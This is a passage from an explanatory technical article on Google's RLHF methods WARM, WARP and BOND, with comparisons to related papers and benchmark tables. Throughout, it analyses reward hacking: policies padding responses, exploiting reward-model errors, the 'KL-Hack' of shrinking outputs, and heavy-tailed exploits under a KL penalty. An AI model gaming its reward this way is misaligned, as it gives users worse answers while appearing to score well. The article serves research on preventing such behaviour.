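In the best-of-N experiments, the reward models only selected among finished summaries. One SFT policy generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another, based on T5, generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts.

WARM chose summaries with higher control rewards than either single model or the ensemble did, and M = 6 did better than M = 2. The improvement over the best single model was at most about 0.35 points with clean labels and 0.6 points with a quarter of the labels swapped. The control scores in these experiments ranged from roughly 3 to 7. PaLM-L preferred WARM's choice to a randomly chosen summary up to 92.5% of the time. It also preferred WARM's choices with M = 6 to those of every other method.

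The most accurate single reward model wasn't always the best at choosing summaries. With the T5 policy, the second most accurate one chose better summaries. Averaging helps here because the developer doesn't have to rely on one model.

The summaries kept improving as N increased, so these experiments showed no collapse, probably because best-of-N sampling stays close to the original policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 when N is 1,000. In the later reinforcement learning experiments, the KL divergence reached several hundred.

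#### Reinforcement learning

Ramé and colleagues then trained policies with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.003. The control reward rose at first and later fell in the pattern of reward hacking that Gao and colleagues had measured. The reward model determined how high it rose and how soon it fell:

| Reward model | Result by the control reward |
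|---|---|
| One model (M = 1) | Lower peak and early collapse |
| Ensemble of two | Early collapse, and clearly below WARM with M = 2 |
| WARM, M = 2 | Better than either single model or the ensemble |
| WARM, M = 6 | Best peak, with a later collapse |
| WARM, M = 10 | Later collapse still, but no higher peak |

The last four models were less accurate than the first six, which may be why averaging all ten didn't raise the peak. The team tested an ensemble of only two models, because larger ones took too much computation, so this experiment doesn't show how WARM with M = 6 compares with an ensemble of six. The comparison at M = 2 is fair, and WARM did clearly better there.

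That result is surprising, since the two methods had nearly equal accuracy on fixed sets of summaries. Training pushes the policy toward responses that score highly, so a rare error in the reward model may matter far more than its effect on average accuracy suggests. Ramé and colleagues offer another possible reason, arguing that averaging the weights makes the score smoother. A small change in the text would then be less likely to cause a large change in reward, which would make reinforcement learning more stable. They did not measure smoothness directly.

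#### The 79.4% win rate

In the paper's best-known result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with WARM at M = 6 won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model.

The judge was PaLM-L, which had also labelled the training data, so the win rate measures how well each policy satisfies the preferences its reward model was trained to copy. It is good evidence that WARM copied those preferences more reliably than the single model did. But if PaLM-L prefers longer summaries even when they are no better, every reward model can learn that preference and the policy can exploit it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share, and the win rate can't detect this one because PaLM-L would also favor the longer summaries when judging.

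Comparisons with the SFT model are less informative, because almost any reinforcement learning beat it. Ramé and colleagues report a win rate against it of 98.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 99.8% for reinforcement learning with WARM.

The results come from one task and from reward models with 1 billion parameters. Ramé and colleagues say that human evaluation would be ideal, but that they used the AI judge because it was cheaper. Independent tests of WARM are also needed to show how far the results extend.

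#### A later collapse

Averaging more models kept the control reward high for longer, but it still fell eventually. The team chose step 3,500 for its best policy because the control reward peaked there. A developer without a comparable check would not know when to stop training, although a later collapse leaves more room for error.

Averaging also makes the reward more reliable, so the policy can move further from the SFT model before the damage outweighs the gain. Ramé and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and found that the best value was lower for WARM than for a single reward model. The KL penalty is still necessary. At 0.001, the KL divergence passed 1,000 and the control reward in some runs fell below zero, far below where training had started.

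Averaging didn't repair all the harm caused by swapped labels. With a quarter of the labels wrong and a coefficient of 0.01, WARM again did better than the single models and the ensemble, but the control reward never rose much above 7. With clean labels and the same coefficient, it reached about 10, although those runs also lasted longer.

*UMM-RM* (2025) applies the same idea within a single reward model by training several parallel "experts" and then merging them by a weighted average, which also reduced reward hacking in its tests. Both methods improve only the reward model. Ramé and colleagues point out that WARM does not address the other problems of RLHF, including how the policy is trained on the reward model's scores.

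## How are policies averaged between rounds of reinforcement learning?

Even with a better reward model, the policy soon learns to exploit it if the KL penalty is weak. Strengthening the penalty reduces this exploitation but also limits how much the policy learns. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tried to improve this trade-off in *WARP* by averaging the weights of policies.

WARP needs an SFT model, a reward model and a collection of prompts. Each round has three stages:

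1. Several copies of the starting model go through reinforcement learning separately. The KL penalty ties each copy to a running average of its own weights instead of to the SFT model.
2. The algorithm merges the trained policies into one.
3. It moves the merged policy part of the way back towards the weights from which the round began. The result is the starting model for the next round.

The reward model stays the same in every round.

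### Stage 1: an anchor that follows the policy

The anchor in WARP is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. It begins as a copy of the starting model, and after every training step the algorithm updates it:

anchor ← (1 − μ) · anchor + μ · policy

The update rate μ is normally 0.01, so each step multiplies the starting weights' share of the anchor by 0.99. That share falls to about half after 69 steps, 37% after 100, and 1% after about 460. Runs last up to 9,000 steps, and in a run of that length the starting weights have almost no share left after the first twentieth.

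From then on, the penalty limits the policy's speed more than its distance from the SFT model. If the policy moved by the same amount in the same direction at every step, the anchor would stay about 100 steps behind, so the penalty would depend only on the movement over those steps, however far the policy had already travelled.

Ramé and colleagues see two advantages in this. The anchor constrains the policy strongly at first and then gradually less, which allows higher rewards later in training. The average of a policy's recent weights is also often slightly better than the policy itself. In their tests, these averages matched or beat the original policies, so the penalty works partly as distillation from a better teacher.

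Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, worked out when a moving anchor keeps training stable. They consider the gap between the policy's weights and the anchor's along one direction, and assume that the reward pushes the policy steadily. Each step multiplies the existing gap by

1 − μ − αβλ

and then adds the latest push. Here α is the learning rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and λ measures how sharply the model's output responds to a change in that direction. With μ at 0.01 and αβλ at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.49 and an old gap halves at each step. At 1.5 the multiplier is −0.51, so the policy overshoots the anchor and swings back, but the swings die out. At 2.5 it is −1.51 and the swings grow until training breaks down. The limit is 1.99.

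### Stage 2: merging policies trained separately

The policies in a round differ only in the order in which they see the prompts. Subtracting the starting weights from a policy's trained weights gives its task vector, which records everything the run changed. WARP combines the task vectors by spherical interpolation. For two policies,

merged = start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

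where δ₁ and δ₂ are the task vectors, Ω is the angle between them, and λ is 0.5 for an equal mixture. The algorithm does this separately for each of the 28 layers of Gemma 7B, because the angle can differ from layer to layer.

In the experiments, the angles were close to 90 degrees. Earlier researchers had found angles of 40 to 80 degrees between models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning produces wider angles because each policy trains on text it generates itself, while supervised models all imitate the same examples.

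When task vectors are at right angles, plain averaging loses much of what the runs have learned. If two such vectors each have length 1, plain averaging adds half of each, and the result has length √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. Spherical interpolation adds sin 45°, or 0.71, of each, so the result has length √(0.71² + 0.71²), or 1. With five such vectors, plain averaging would reduce the length to 0.45, while spherical interpolation would keep it at 1.

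In this example, the two methods move in the same direction but by different distances, so multiplying the plain average's change by 1.41 would reproduce the spherical result exactly. Real task vectors are less regular. When Ramé and colleagues scaled up plain averages this way, the results were about as good as spherical interpolation at low KL divergence from the SFT model but worse at high KL. Without scaling, plain averaging mainly lowered the KL, while spherical interpolation mainly raised the reward.

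The same arithmetic shows what merging does to shared and unshared changes. Suppose both runs learn one small change in common, and each also learns many changes of its own:

| Change learned by | Strength after plain averaging | Strength after spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.50 | About 0.71 |
| Both runs | 1.00 | About 1.41 |

Spherical interpolation makes a change shared by both runs stronger than it was in either one. This may explain why the merged policies earned higher rewards than the individual policies. But runs trained on the same reward model will probably learn to exploit some of the same flaws in it, and merging would strengthen those exploits too.

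The formula covers only two policies, so WARP merges any others in one at a time. Ramé and colleagues say this generalizes the formula "certainly suboptimally". It doesn't weight the policies equally. For example, three task vectors at right angles to one another receive weights of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. The order of merging made little difference to performance.

### Stage 3: part of the way back

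The last stage draws a straight line between the round's starting weights and the merged policy, and picks a point on it:

new start = (1 − η) · start + η · merged

In the example, the merged change had a length of 1, so moving halfway back to the initial weights (η = 0.5) leaves a length of 0.5. Ramé and colleagues normally set η to 0.3, which discards 70% of the change.

Discarding so much makes sense only if the reward falls more slowly than the KL divergence as the weights move back toward the initialization. Ramé and colleagues show that, for small changes, where a model's output responds almost linearly to its weights, the KL divergence falls at least in proportion to η. They assume that the reward falls at most in proportion, and their measurements support this. If the merged policy has a KL divergence of 100 and has gained 1 point of reward, the half-way model should have a KL divergence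 of at most 50 and keep at least half a point.

The best value of η depends on how much training remains. Starting the second round with η at 0.5 gave better results at high KL divergence, while 0.3 was better below 65. A developer able to run many rounds can therefore use a smaller η.

WARP moves the weights back towards those at the start of the current round, which from the second round on are no longer the SFT model's. Moving them back towards the SFT model instead gave similar results, but Ramé and colleagues preferred to move steadily into regions of higher KL. WARP therefore slows the drift from the SFT model but does not limit how far it can go.

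### The KL–reward curve

A policy can easily reach a high reward by drifting from the SFT model, so Ramé and colleagues plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from that model. A policy is better if it has more reward or less drift, and one method beats another if its curve is higher at every KL. Ordinary training produces a curve as the policy moves away from the SFT model, while WARP produces one by varying η after the merge.

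The KL axis represents the pre-trained knowledge and variety of responses that a policy may lose during reinforcement learning. In the experiments, a policy's responses to the same prompt became more alike as its KL divergence rose.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on the first-generation Gemma 7B with conversation prompts, using the REINFORCE algorithm and 128 responses per step. They began with the anchor alone:

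| Anchor | Penalty strength β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | KL passed 200 after about 1,000 steps, and the team stopped the run |
| SFT model | 0.01 | Matched the EMA anchor at low KL, then levelled off at a reward of about −0.46 |
| SFT model | 0.1 | Levelled off at a reward of about −0.62 |
| EMA | 0.1 | Kept improving, with the highest curve |

Ramé and colleagues chart the rewards at equal KL but don't list the values, so the two plateaus are the clearest figures available. Merging two policies and moving part of the way back toward the starting point gave curves above both training runs. Merging more policies, up to five, raised the curve further. Moving back helped much less with a single policy, and first averaging four checkpoints from that policy's run didn't help, as they had also found with reward models.

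The full experiment had five rounds with two policies in each. The curve rose in every round, by less each time.

### Comparisons with other models

The team also compared the policies with open models from Mistral. On each held-out prompt, a judge chose between two responses. The judge was probably a language model, since the paper cites research on using them as judges. A response earned 1.5 points for being much better, 1 for better, 0.5 for slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative points for losing. The table gives average scores.

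| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B, version 2 | Against Mistral 7B, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| One policy with an EMA anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

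A single policy with an EMA anchor did about as well as Google's released Gemma 1.1. The first merge added 0.05 to 0.07 points, and the next two rounds added 0.03 to 0.05 more. After that, the scores stopped rising. All the gains are small on this scale, where a policy rated "slightly better" every time would score 0.5.

The policy from the third round also beat Gemma 1.1 on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
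|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These results show that a policy can go through three rounds of WARP without losing its general abilities. How much the averaging contributed is unclear, because Gemma 1.1 was trained in a separate process and the table has no scores for the SFT model or for a single policy with an EMA anchor.

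WARP also takes much more training. Each policy trained for 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in each of the next two and 5,000 in each of the last two. Together, the two policies trained for 46,000 steps by the end of round 3 and 66,000 by the end of round 5, roughly five and seven times as many as one 9,000-step run. The paper reports no single run with the same total compute. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug", since it lets developers use more compute to get a better policy.

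### Other ways to average policies and anchors

In WARP, Ramé and colleagues build on rewarded soups, a 2023 method that trains one policy for each of several rewards and then takes a plain weighted average of the policies. A developer can shift the balance between rewards such as helpfulness and brevity by changing each policy's share of the average, with no further training. WARP normally trains every policy on the same reward and merges them to increase that reward, but it can also combine policies trained on different rewards.

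A fixed anchor can also be an average. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) trained two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds and used the average of their weights as the anchor. The policy started from one of the two models. Even before reinforcement learning, the averaged model received a higher reward than either of them.

The SALSA paper compared its method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, anchored to one SFT model, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons across three models and three sets of prompts, counting a tie as half a win. Its highest win rate was with Gemma 2B, from 37 wins, 14 losses and 109 ties. The averaged anchor also allowed a much weaker penalty. SALSA did best with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, at which ordinary PPO produced gibberish.

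A strong penalty caused a different failure. SALSA's policy learned to exploit the penalty by writing shorter and shorter responses until they almost disappeared, because an empty response has a KL divergence of zero. Chegini and colleagues call this the "KL-Hack". A likely reason is that SALSA's policy starts some distance from its anchor, so it incurs a penalty from the first step and can reduce it by writing less.

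A variant of SALSA that anchored the policy to both SFT models with two separate penalties won only 48.4% and 47.2% of comparisons with PPO on two sets of prompts. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two KL penalties are equivalent to one penalty with a blended anchor, which averages the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. Suppose one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. With equal penalties, the blended anchor gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The failed variant therefore also used an averaged anchor, but it averaged the models' outputs, whereas SALSA averages their weights.

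He and colleagues got better results by blending different models in the same way. Their anchor combines the starting policy with the current one, so it moves during training, as WARP's does. But the starting policy keeps a fixed share of their anchor, whereas its share of WARP's soon disappears. In comparisons judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts about helpfulness, PPO with both penalties beat ordinary PPO 58.5% of the time, and 60.4% when it also kept PPO's usual limit on the size of each update.

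Zhang and Ba used an EMA anchor to train models for mathematics and for answering questions with a search engine. WARP adds up the KL penalty over a whole response, which penalises each token for all the drift that comes after it. Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for its own drift, which they found works better for long reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for the standard algorithm GRPO. With search, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. Zhang and Ba also used a more precise estimate of the KL divergence, so the gains aren't due to the anchor alone. But the scores measure correct answers, so a learned reward model can't inflate them.

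### Does a better curve mean less reward hacking?

The reward on WARP's curve comes from the same reward model used to train the policies. A higher curve could mean that the policy gives better answers for the same drift, or that it exploits the reward model more efficiently, as policies trained with a KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In WARM, a separate control model helped distinguish these cases. For WARP, Ramé and colleagues trained on the largest reward model available, so no larger one could serve as a control. They acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only near the SFT model and that a policy can hack it further away.

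In WARP's results, responses grew longer as KL rose, and policies from the third round wrote longer responses than policies from the first at the same KL. Ramé and colleagues count this as reward hacking. The longer responses probably account for at least part of the rise in the curve between rounds.

One remedy tested for long responses subtracts 0.0005 points from the reward per unit of length. If the unit is a token, 320 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.16 points, which equals the gap between the two plateaus in the anchor experiment. A policy trained with this deduction wrote much shorter responses. Merging it with a policy trained without the deduction reduced the length and improved the KL–reward curve. But a deduction like this works only for a flaw that developers already know about.

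The judged comparisons are a more independent check, and they suggest that the first three rounds improved the policy. In rounds 4 and 5, the reward kept rising while the judged scores stayed flat or fell by 0.01 or 0.02. Changes that small could be noise, but early over-optimisation would also make the reward rise without any gain in preference.

Stage 3 undoes most of each round's changes, so it might be expected to remove exploits. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of partial reset in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a separate 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model each time. A round could start from the SFT model, from the previous policy, or from a point between the previous policy and the weights that policy had started from, as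 in WARP.

Starting again from the SFT model was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. The other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Moving a policy only partway back to the SFT model can evidently leave behaviours that later training doesn't remove. This problem could be worse in WARP, because its reward model never changes and continues to reward an old exploit. However, Wolf and colleagues used small models and trained one policy per round, so they didn't test whether merging removes exploits learned in only one run.

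### When a small KL divergence is no protection

Comparing policies at equal KL assumes that a policy near the SFT model can't do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and examine how often the error is extremely large. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

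Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³, so one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a policy writes such responses once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves like the SFT model, its average reward rises by at least 1 point, but its KL divergence is only about 0.013. If it instead writes responses with errors above a million once in 10,000 times, its average reward rises by at least 100 points, even though the other 9,999 responses are no better than before. Its KL divergence is then about 0.003, so the penalty at WARP's usual strength of 0.1 is only 0.0003 points.

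Rarer and more extreme responses therefore bring more reward with less drift. This doesn't happen with light tails. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t, gaining 1 point in the same way would require a KL divergence of nearly 1, and choosing even rarer responses wouldn't reduce it.

The argument applies directly to the KL–reward curve. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. At a fixed KL divergence, it can raise its reward by making the hacks more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse, and WARP's chart would show this as an improvement.

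Ramé and colleagues could answer that real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would receive extreme scores from the larger model. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they couldn't search every sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

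A policy also has to find an exploit before it can learn it. Three rounds of WARP generated about 5.9 million responses, so if the probabilities had stayed fixed, a one-in-a-billion response would have had about a 0.6% chance of appearing. Training does change them, and a policy could reach an extreme response through a series of milder ones. But Kwa and colleagues agree that the worst case is only one of many high-reward policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

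The strongest evidence for WARP comes from tests that don't use its reward model. Its policy solved 66.8% of GSM8K problems, up from 55.6% for Gemma 1.1, and won more comparisons with Mixtral. A policy that had learned only to trigger rare scoring errors would be unlikely to make these gains.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that true quality improves either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments still fell, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality. A preference for length can create such a dependence, since padding raises the score while making the answer worse. Using a moving anchor or averaging policies doesn't correct these errors, because neither method changes the reward model's scores.

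## How does BOND train a model to match best-of-N sampling?

WARM improves the reward model, and WARP combines trained policies. BOND, the other method that Google cites for Gemma 3, changes the target of reinforcement learning. The policy learns to write the responses that best-of-N sampling would pick, instead of learning to maximise its average score.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which best-of-N sampling gave better results than reinforcement learning for the same drift from the starting model. But with N at 16, a chatbot has to generate and score 16 responses to every prompt and discard 15. Sessa and colleagues designed BOND to move this extra computation into training, so that the finished model generates only one response per prompt.

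### The probabilities behind best-of-N

To imitate best-of-N sampling, a developer has to know how likely it is to return each response. Suppose that different responses never get the same score. The best of N samples scores at or below a given level only if all N samples do. Let F(y) be the share of the starting model's samples that score at or below response y, and F₋(y) the share that score strictly below it. Then

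probability of returning y = F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N

Take a prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | F₋ | F | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 |
| Middle score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Highest score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

For the top answer with N = 4, the formula gives 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, the chance that at least one of the four samples is that answer. The middle answer becomes slightly more common with four samples because it often beats the worst answer. With 16 samples, it almost disappears.

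Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-N beats a single response from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. All N + 1 responses come from the same model, so the single response has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best.

The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is an upper bound, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. In the example, the true values are 0.56 and 1.47. The true KL there can't exceed 1.61, its value when the model always gives the top answer, but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, because each one is very unlikely.

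### Turning ranks into rewards

Best-of-N sampling can also be written as a form of RLHF. Sessa and colleagues show that its distribution maximizes the usual objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, when the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(N − 1). This leaves out a small correction for drawing the same response more than once. In the example, the rewards for the three answers are −0.69, −0.22 and 0.

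N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, with β equal to 1/3 for four samples and 1/15 for 16. The logarithm also puts the most weight on avoiding bad responses. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives another reason to expect the two approaches to behave similarly. Under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N and the ideal KL-penalised policy become roughly the same as responses get longer, provided N grows with response length.

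A training algorithm can't calculate F(y) exactly, because that would mean scoring every possible response. BOND estimates it by drawing some responses from the starting model and calculating the share that score no higher than y. Large values of N magnify errors in this estimate. If the true share is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the target probability for the response is about 6% too high with N = 2 but more than double the correct value with N = 16.

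### The Jeffreys divergence

BOND then has to bring the policy close to the best-of-N distribution. It uses a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(best-of-N ‖ policy) + w · KL(policy ‖ best-of-N)

The forward part amounts to SFT on the winning responses. The reverse part, which Sessa and colleagues call backward KL, is reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses with log F(y) as the reward. As in teacher distillation, forward KL alone can leave the policy spread over too many responses, while reverse KL alone can make it concentrate on too few.

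Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on XSum, a news summarisation task. The policy and the reward model were both T5 models, and the reward model checked whether the article supported the summary. They estimated the ranks from 16 responses per prompt during training and 32 during evaluation. With N = 8, an equal mixture (w = 0.5) reduced both forward and reverse KL, while training on either alone left the other higher. The equal mixture also raised the ranks of the policy's summaries about as much as reverse KL alone, and much more than forward KL alone. The pattern was the same for N = 4 and N = 16.

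### Repeating with a small N

Large values of N take a lot of compute, are sensitive to estimation errors and eventually do harm if the reward model is flawed. Iterative BOND therefore keeps N at 2 or 4 and repeats the process, sampling each time from a recent copy of the policy, called the anchor. When N is 2, each successful round doubles the effective N, the number of samples best-of-N would need from the starting model to give the same result.

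Sessa and colleagues tested iterative BOND on XSum, updating the anchor every 1,000 steps, and compared it with ordinary BOND at N = 4, 8 and 16. Ordinary BOND stopped improving, sooner with smaller N, while iterative BOND kept raising the reward throughout. At any given KL divergence, the two versions reached about the same reward. Iteration therefore reduced the compute needed and let training go further, but it didn't improve the trade-off between reward and drift.

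### The J-BOND algorithm

J-BOND is the practical version, which needs only three responses per prompt. In each step:

1. The policy writes one response and the anchor writes two.
2. The algorithm trains the policy to reproduce the anchor's higher-scoring response. This is the forward KL part.
3. The policy's own response earns −2.77 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting from the anchor and uses the result for reinforcement learning. This is the reverse KL part.
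4. An extra KL penalty of adjustable strength can hold the policy closer to the anchor.
5. The anchor moves a small part of the way towards the updated policy, often 2%, as an EMA like the one in WARP.

A response that scores below both anchor responses gets a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, and any other response gets 0. This value gives the correct average reward for a response of median quality, which has a one in four chance of scoring below both anchors and so earns −2.77/4 = −0.69 on average, equal to the target of log 0.5. The match is less exact for better and worse responses. A response better than 90% of the anchor's earns −0.03 on average instead of −0.11, and one in the bottom 1% earns −2.72 instead of −4.61. The reward therefore separates poor responses from decent ones but gives good responses nearly the same average reward as the best.

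### Results on Gemma

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on the first-generation Gemma models, using conversation prompts and a large reward model. They weighted the two kinds of KL equally. They plot the results as curves without listing the values.

| Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Anchor moving 2% per step, against one replaced every 50 steps | Same reward with much less drift |
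| 2B | Anchor moving 1%, 5% or 10% per step | Faster anchors raised the reward faster |
| 2B | Extra KL penalty of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 | Stronger penalties slowed drift and could give more reward at the same KL |
| 7B | J-BOND, against REINFORCE with a β of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | J-BOND had more reward at the same KL than all four |

The comparison with REINFORCE doesn't isolate the benefit of imitating best-of-N, because J-BOND also used a moving anchor instead of a fixed one and generated three responses per prompt at each step instead of two. As with WARP's curves, the reward model used in training also scored the results, so some of the gain could come from reward hacking.

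Sessa and colleagues write in the BOND paper that J-BOND was the algorithm used to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, a detail the Gemma reports leave out. They write that it was also used for RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, two related families of open models. J-BOND is therefore the method that the Gemma 1.1 release notes call "novel". The Gemma Team describes the algorithm for Gemma 2 as similar, so Gemma 2 probably used a form of J-BOND too.

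Much of J-BOND's advantage over ordinary REINFORCE may come from the moving anchor. In the WARP experiments, a single policy trained by REINFORCE with an EMA anchor did almost exactly as well as Gemma 1.1 against three Mistral models. The comparison is rough and indirect, because that policy and Gemma 1.1 may have had different training data and reward models.

### Other ways to learn from best-of-N

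Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derived the same target in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* but used only reverse KL. They tested their method, vBoN, by training a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. In each of two comparisons, vBoN produced half of the points with the best trade-offs among the trained models. The rest came from PPO, DPO (which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) and BoNBoN (which combines SFT on the best response with a contrast between the best and the worst). Actual best-of-N sampling still did better than any of them. SFT on the winning responses alone did poorly, which agrees with the XSum result for forward KL.

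*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-N, without any pull back to the starting model, converges to a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, as judged by the reward model. In the three-answer example, this policy would always give the top answer. If each round also mixes in a fixed share of the starting model, the process converges to a compromise between winning and staying close to that model.

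WIND aims for nearly the same end point as BOND with less sampling. Its developers compared it with a variant of J-BOND on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.78, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20. The variant's scores on GSM8K and MMLU barely changed. The MT-Bench drop is small enough to be noise, but the variant did not show the steady improvement that Sessa and colleagues saw in their reward curves.

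Google DeepMind researchers have also tried the opposite approach, keeping best-of-N sampling and training the model to benefit from it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) reports raising Gemma 2B's best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples rose from 60.0% to 67.0%.

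Their method for tasks with right and wrong answers gives more weight to correct solutions of hard problems. With N = 32, a correct answer gets a weight of about 8 if the model solves the problem 5% of the time, but almost zero if it solves the problem half the time, because 32 attempts would then nearly always include a correct answer. This weighting encourages variety, whereas BOND concentrates probability on the responses that already score well.

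### What ranking changes about reward hacking

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND is more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF, because its reward depends only on rank and mainly discourages bad responses. They didn't test this, but the result can be predicted from the formula for best-of-N.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses contain an exploit, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above everything else. In ordinary RLHF with a β of 0.1, switching entirely to the exploit costs 0.46 points in KL penalty and gains almost 1,000, so the ideal policy would use it nearly every time. Best-of-N only registers that the exploit ranks first:

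| Target | Share of responses with the exploit |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% |
| Best of 4 | 4% |
| Best of 16 | 15% |
| Five rounds of best-of-2 | 28% |
| Ten rounds of best-of-2 | Over 99% |

Ranking makes the size of the error irrelevant, which removes much of the danger from heavy-tailed errors. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before. A one-in-a-billion exploit would still be only about one in a million after ten rounds of best-of-2, however high its score.

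But ranking also exaggerates small errors in the reward. If the exploit scored only 0.01 points above other responses that all scored the same, best-of-4 would still raise its share from 1% to about 4%, while ordinary RLHF at the same β would raise it to about 1.1%. And if the reward model consistently ranks padded answers above concise ones, BOND trains the policy to pad its answers.

BOND therefore depends on a reward model that ranks responses correctly, and WARM could help provide one. In the earlier example of a reward model that favors summaries ending in an exclamation mark, the weight-averaged model again ranks an accurate summary above an inaccurate one that ends with the mark, unless all the runs share this quirk.

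### Over-optimisation as N grows

A policy that matched best-of-N perfectly would also have its faults at the same effective N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse these faults mathematically. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the starting model's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

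C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

where C is larger when the starting model rarely writes the comparison policy's responses. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because best-of-N can make badly scored responses up to N times as common, which can multiply the average squared error by N. With an ε of 0.1, the second term is 0.2 for N = 4 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, for N = 100.

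The best N scales roughly as ε to the power −2/3, so cutting the reward model's error to one eighth raises the best N about fourfold. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-N does get this much worse as N grows. They propose a "pessimistic" method that limits how strongly selection can favour unlikely responses with high scores, and its guarantee doesn't weaken with more samples.

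They tested both methods on school math problems from GSM8K, drawing up to 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
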